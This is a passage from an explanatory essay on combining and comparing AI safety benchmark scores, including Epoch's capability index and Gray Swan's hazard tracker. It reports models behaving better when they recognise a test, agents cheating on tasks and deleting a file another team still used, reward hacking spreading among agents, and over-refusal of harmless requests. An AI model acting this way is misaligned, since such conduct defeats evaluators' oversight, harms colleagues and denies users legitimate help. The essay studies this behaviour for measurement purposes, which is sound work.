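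Using the anchors' median shift instead of the average would largely solve the problem here, because 15 of the 20 haven't leaked. It wouldn't help if all 20 had leaked. Saved open-weight models from before the leak offer a separate check. If one scores 0.9 on the old scale and 0.4 on the new tests, the difference implies an adjustment of 0.5. The maintainers should then investigate why the anchors imply 1.3.

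Systems that recognise a test and behave better than usual cause a similar error. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction covered every test, the models' measured safety rose by a median of 1.69 points. A check for improbable patterns of passes and failures caught only 35% of these runs. Comparing each model with its own earlier score caught 84%, but that comparison is less useful for a new version of a model, which may actually be safer.

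### Safety is more than one scale

The formula gives each system a single safety level, but the evidence is against this. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues looked for common factors behind the eight benchmarks, one factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but say the data don't clearly show whether there are two factors or three.

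Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Scores on two benchmarks of harmful requests had correlations of −0.67 to −0.77 with scores on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless requests. An average of the two kinds of benchmark therefore depends mostly on how much weight each kind gets. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to how strictly models refused.

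Putting several hazards on one scale can also distort the linking. Suppose all the anchors are about self-harm, and developers spend a year improving their systems on self-harm but not on fraud. The anchors will look easier compared with the other tests, and the adjustment will raise every system's fraud scores too. Leaked anchors cause the same error. The maintainers should link scores for each hazard separately, using anchors for that hazard.

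### Tests that favour some model families

Two systems can be equally capable overall but do badly on different questions, perhaps because their developers used different training data. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) measured how much this affects rankings. They used results from thousands of versions of five open model families on five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For each benchmark, they kept the half of the questions that least favoured any family, while preserving the balance of subjects and difficulty, and ranked the models again.

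The overall rankings barely changed, and only 2.5–4.2% of all comparisons between families reversed. But among pairs from different families that had been within one percentage point of each other, 31–47% swapped places on four of the benchmarks. Randomly chosen halves with the same balance reversed only 11–25% of these close pairs, so shorter tests explain only part of the effect. On the fifth benchmark, about a third of the close pairs swapped places with either method.

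No model family had a consistent advantage across the benchmarks, so a repository can't make scores comparable by applying a standard correction for each developer. Hazard tests may well have the same problem, although these benchmarks weren't hazard tests.

A repository's maintainers should treat systems whose scores differ by less than a point as tied, unless they have checked that the systems' order stays the same with a different selection of tests.

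### Too few systems to fit the model

A hazard repository may have results from only 20 or 30 systems, while exam boards have thousands of candidates. If a test happens to separate the safer systems perfectly from the rest, the best-fitting value of *a* is infinite. A system that passes every test also has no finite best-fitting safety level.

Even with 192 models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got unstable estimates at first. They split the models in half, found the 25 tests with the highest *a* in one half, and estimated *a* for those tests again in the other. On two benchmarks, the new estimates were only 28% and 38% of the original ones. Adding assumptions that pull extreme estimates towards more typical values raised those figures to 68% and 76%.

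A small repository could set *a* to 1 for every test, which leaves far fewer values to estimate. The assumption is false, since *a* varied about tenfold within each of the eight benchmarks, but a crude model may still predict results better than one with hundreds of unreliable estimates. The maintainers can check by fitting both models without some of the results and seeing which predicts those results better.

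### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses these ideas to combine capability benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models on one scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks, using a method described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). An overview of the index lists 41 benchmarks, which Epoch AI connects through models tested on more than one of them.

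The formula above applies here too, with a model's capability in place of *t* and a whole benchmark in place of a single test. The slope *a* determines how quickly a model's score rises with its capability. For example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model therefore needs to gain about 35 ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

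Epoch AI fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores determine the scale's zero point and the size of one point. Every other model gets a 90% interval for its position relative to those two.

The scale still depends on the formula. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index to IQ and argues that a ten-point gain may not mean the same improvement everywhere on the scale. The index is therefore better for ranking models than for judging whether one advance was twice as big as another.

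Merging also fails when two sets of results overlap too little. Anthropic used the same method as the public index to build its own version, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a third-party summary titled *Epoch AI*, the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable because the internal and external data have little overlap.

A hazard index would also have difficulty placing safe systems accurately. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about where a model belongs. A chatbot that fails 2% of hazard tests scores 98%, which is outside that range. A repository therefore needs tests that safe systems fail fairly often, and contributors usually find those by attacking particular systems.

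### Tests chosen because one system failed them

Suppose chatbots X and Y are equally safe, and each fails 100 of 1,000 proposed tests, though mostly different ones. A contributor who has access only to X submits the 100 tests that X failed. On those tests, X's failure rate is 100% and Y's is about 10%.

Part of X's result is bad luck. Suppose X always fails 50 of the 100 tests and fails each of the other 50 half the time. A new run would then produce about 75 failures. The repository should always discard the run that a contributor used to find a test and score a new run instead, but X would still look more than seven times as dangerous as Y. If the repository added the 100 tests to 1,000 ordinary ones, X would fail 15.9% of the total and Y would fail 10%.

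Attacking both systems equally makes the comparison between them fair. If contributors found 100 tests against each, X and Y would both fail about 85 of the 200, or 42.5%. But chatbot Z, which is just as safe and came out after contributors had finished, would fail about 20, or 10%. Every new system would look much safer than the ones before it. *General capability* makes a related objection, that benchmarks of ability depend partly on the models that existed when people wrote them.

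A better remedy is to score each system only on tests that contributors found using other developers' systems. X and Z would then each fail about 10% of the tests found using Y. Tests found using other models from X's developer are also excluded from X's score because those models may share X's weaknesses.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) uses software to search for prompts that a target model passes about half the time, instead of the most damaging ones it can find. The software then runs the selected prompts on a reference panel of other models to place them on a common scale. The panel makes the difficulty estimates fairer to later systems, but the target may still be at a disadvantage. If equally safe models pass 90% of the prompts and the target passes 50%, the target's estimated safety will be about 2.2 points too low when *a* is 1. The repository should use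 such prompts to score systems other than the target.

Contributors may also single out a developer they dislike. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety results that the security company launched on 1 December 2026, draws on competitions in which people attack anonymous models for prizes. Anonymity makes it harder to target a particular developer, but people can still spend more time on whichever model breaks most easily. A repository should therefore also assign targets at random and run every successful attack on every system.

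### Would Gray Swan's ranking survive new scenarios?

One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It scores 20 models, each by its average over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios come from 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

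Each scenario makes up 4% of the score. The last column below shows how many scenarios would produce a model's score if it always cheated in those and never in the others.

| Model | Cheating rate | Equivalent scenarios out of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 0.2 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% | 1.0 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 2.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 12.7 |
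| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 15.7 |

Replacing a single scenario could change the order at the top. If Gray Swan replaced a scenario in which GPT-6.2 Astra never cheats with one in which it always does, Astra's cheating rate would rise to 4.8%, putting it behind both Claude models if their rates didn't change. One replacement could also close the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon. Putting Grok 4.7 ahead of Fable would take at least six replacements, even if Grok always cheated and Fable never did in the old scenarios, and the reverse was true in the new ones.

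Those are worst cases, and the margins of error are a fairer basis for comparison. Faisal reports a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. If Gemini 4 Neon's range is about as wide and the two results are independent, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 4.7 points, which is larger than the 3.9-point gap. Both models were tested on the same scenarios, so comparing them scenario by scenario might be more precise. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so anyone can leave out each of the 11 environments in turn and check whether the ranking changes.

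The broad division between the leading models and the bottom two would probably hold on a new set of similar scenarios, but a different kind of scenario might change the results more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. If some models are more easily influenced than others, adding team scenarios could reorder even models with widely separated scores.

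The ranking on cheating doesn't carry over to every other hazard. Google's newest Gemini models do worse than the leaders on cheating but, according to Faisal, are among the strongest at resisting instructions that attackers hide in the material an agent reads.

### When to publish no common score

A repository should decide in advance how large a difference matters to its users, and refuse to link two releases if the linking error is larger than that. It should also refuse in these cases:

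| Problem | What to publish instead |
|---|---|
| The releases share too few tests and systems | Separate scores, each with its release number |
| Anchors and saved models imply clearly different adjustments | Separate scores until the maintainers find the cause |
| The scores cover different hazards | One score for each hazard |
| Contributors found many of the tests by attacking one of the systems | A comparison on the remaining tests |
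| Leaving out one environment changes the order | A tie |
| A system passes almost every test | Its failure rate and a plausible upper limit, with no position on the scale |

The maintainers will face pressure to make exceptions, particularly from a developer whose new system would rank first. Publishing the limits before testing starts makes that pressure easier to resist. Readers will compare the separate scores anyway, so a warning that they aren't comparable should appear next to each one.
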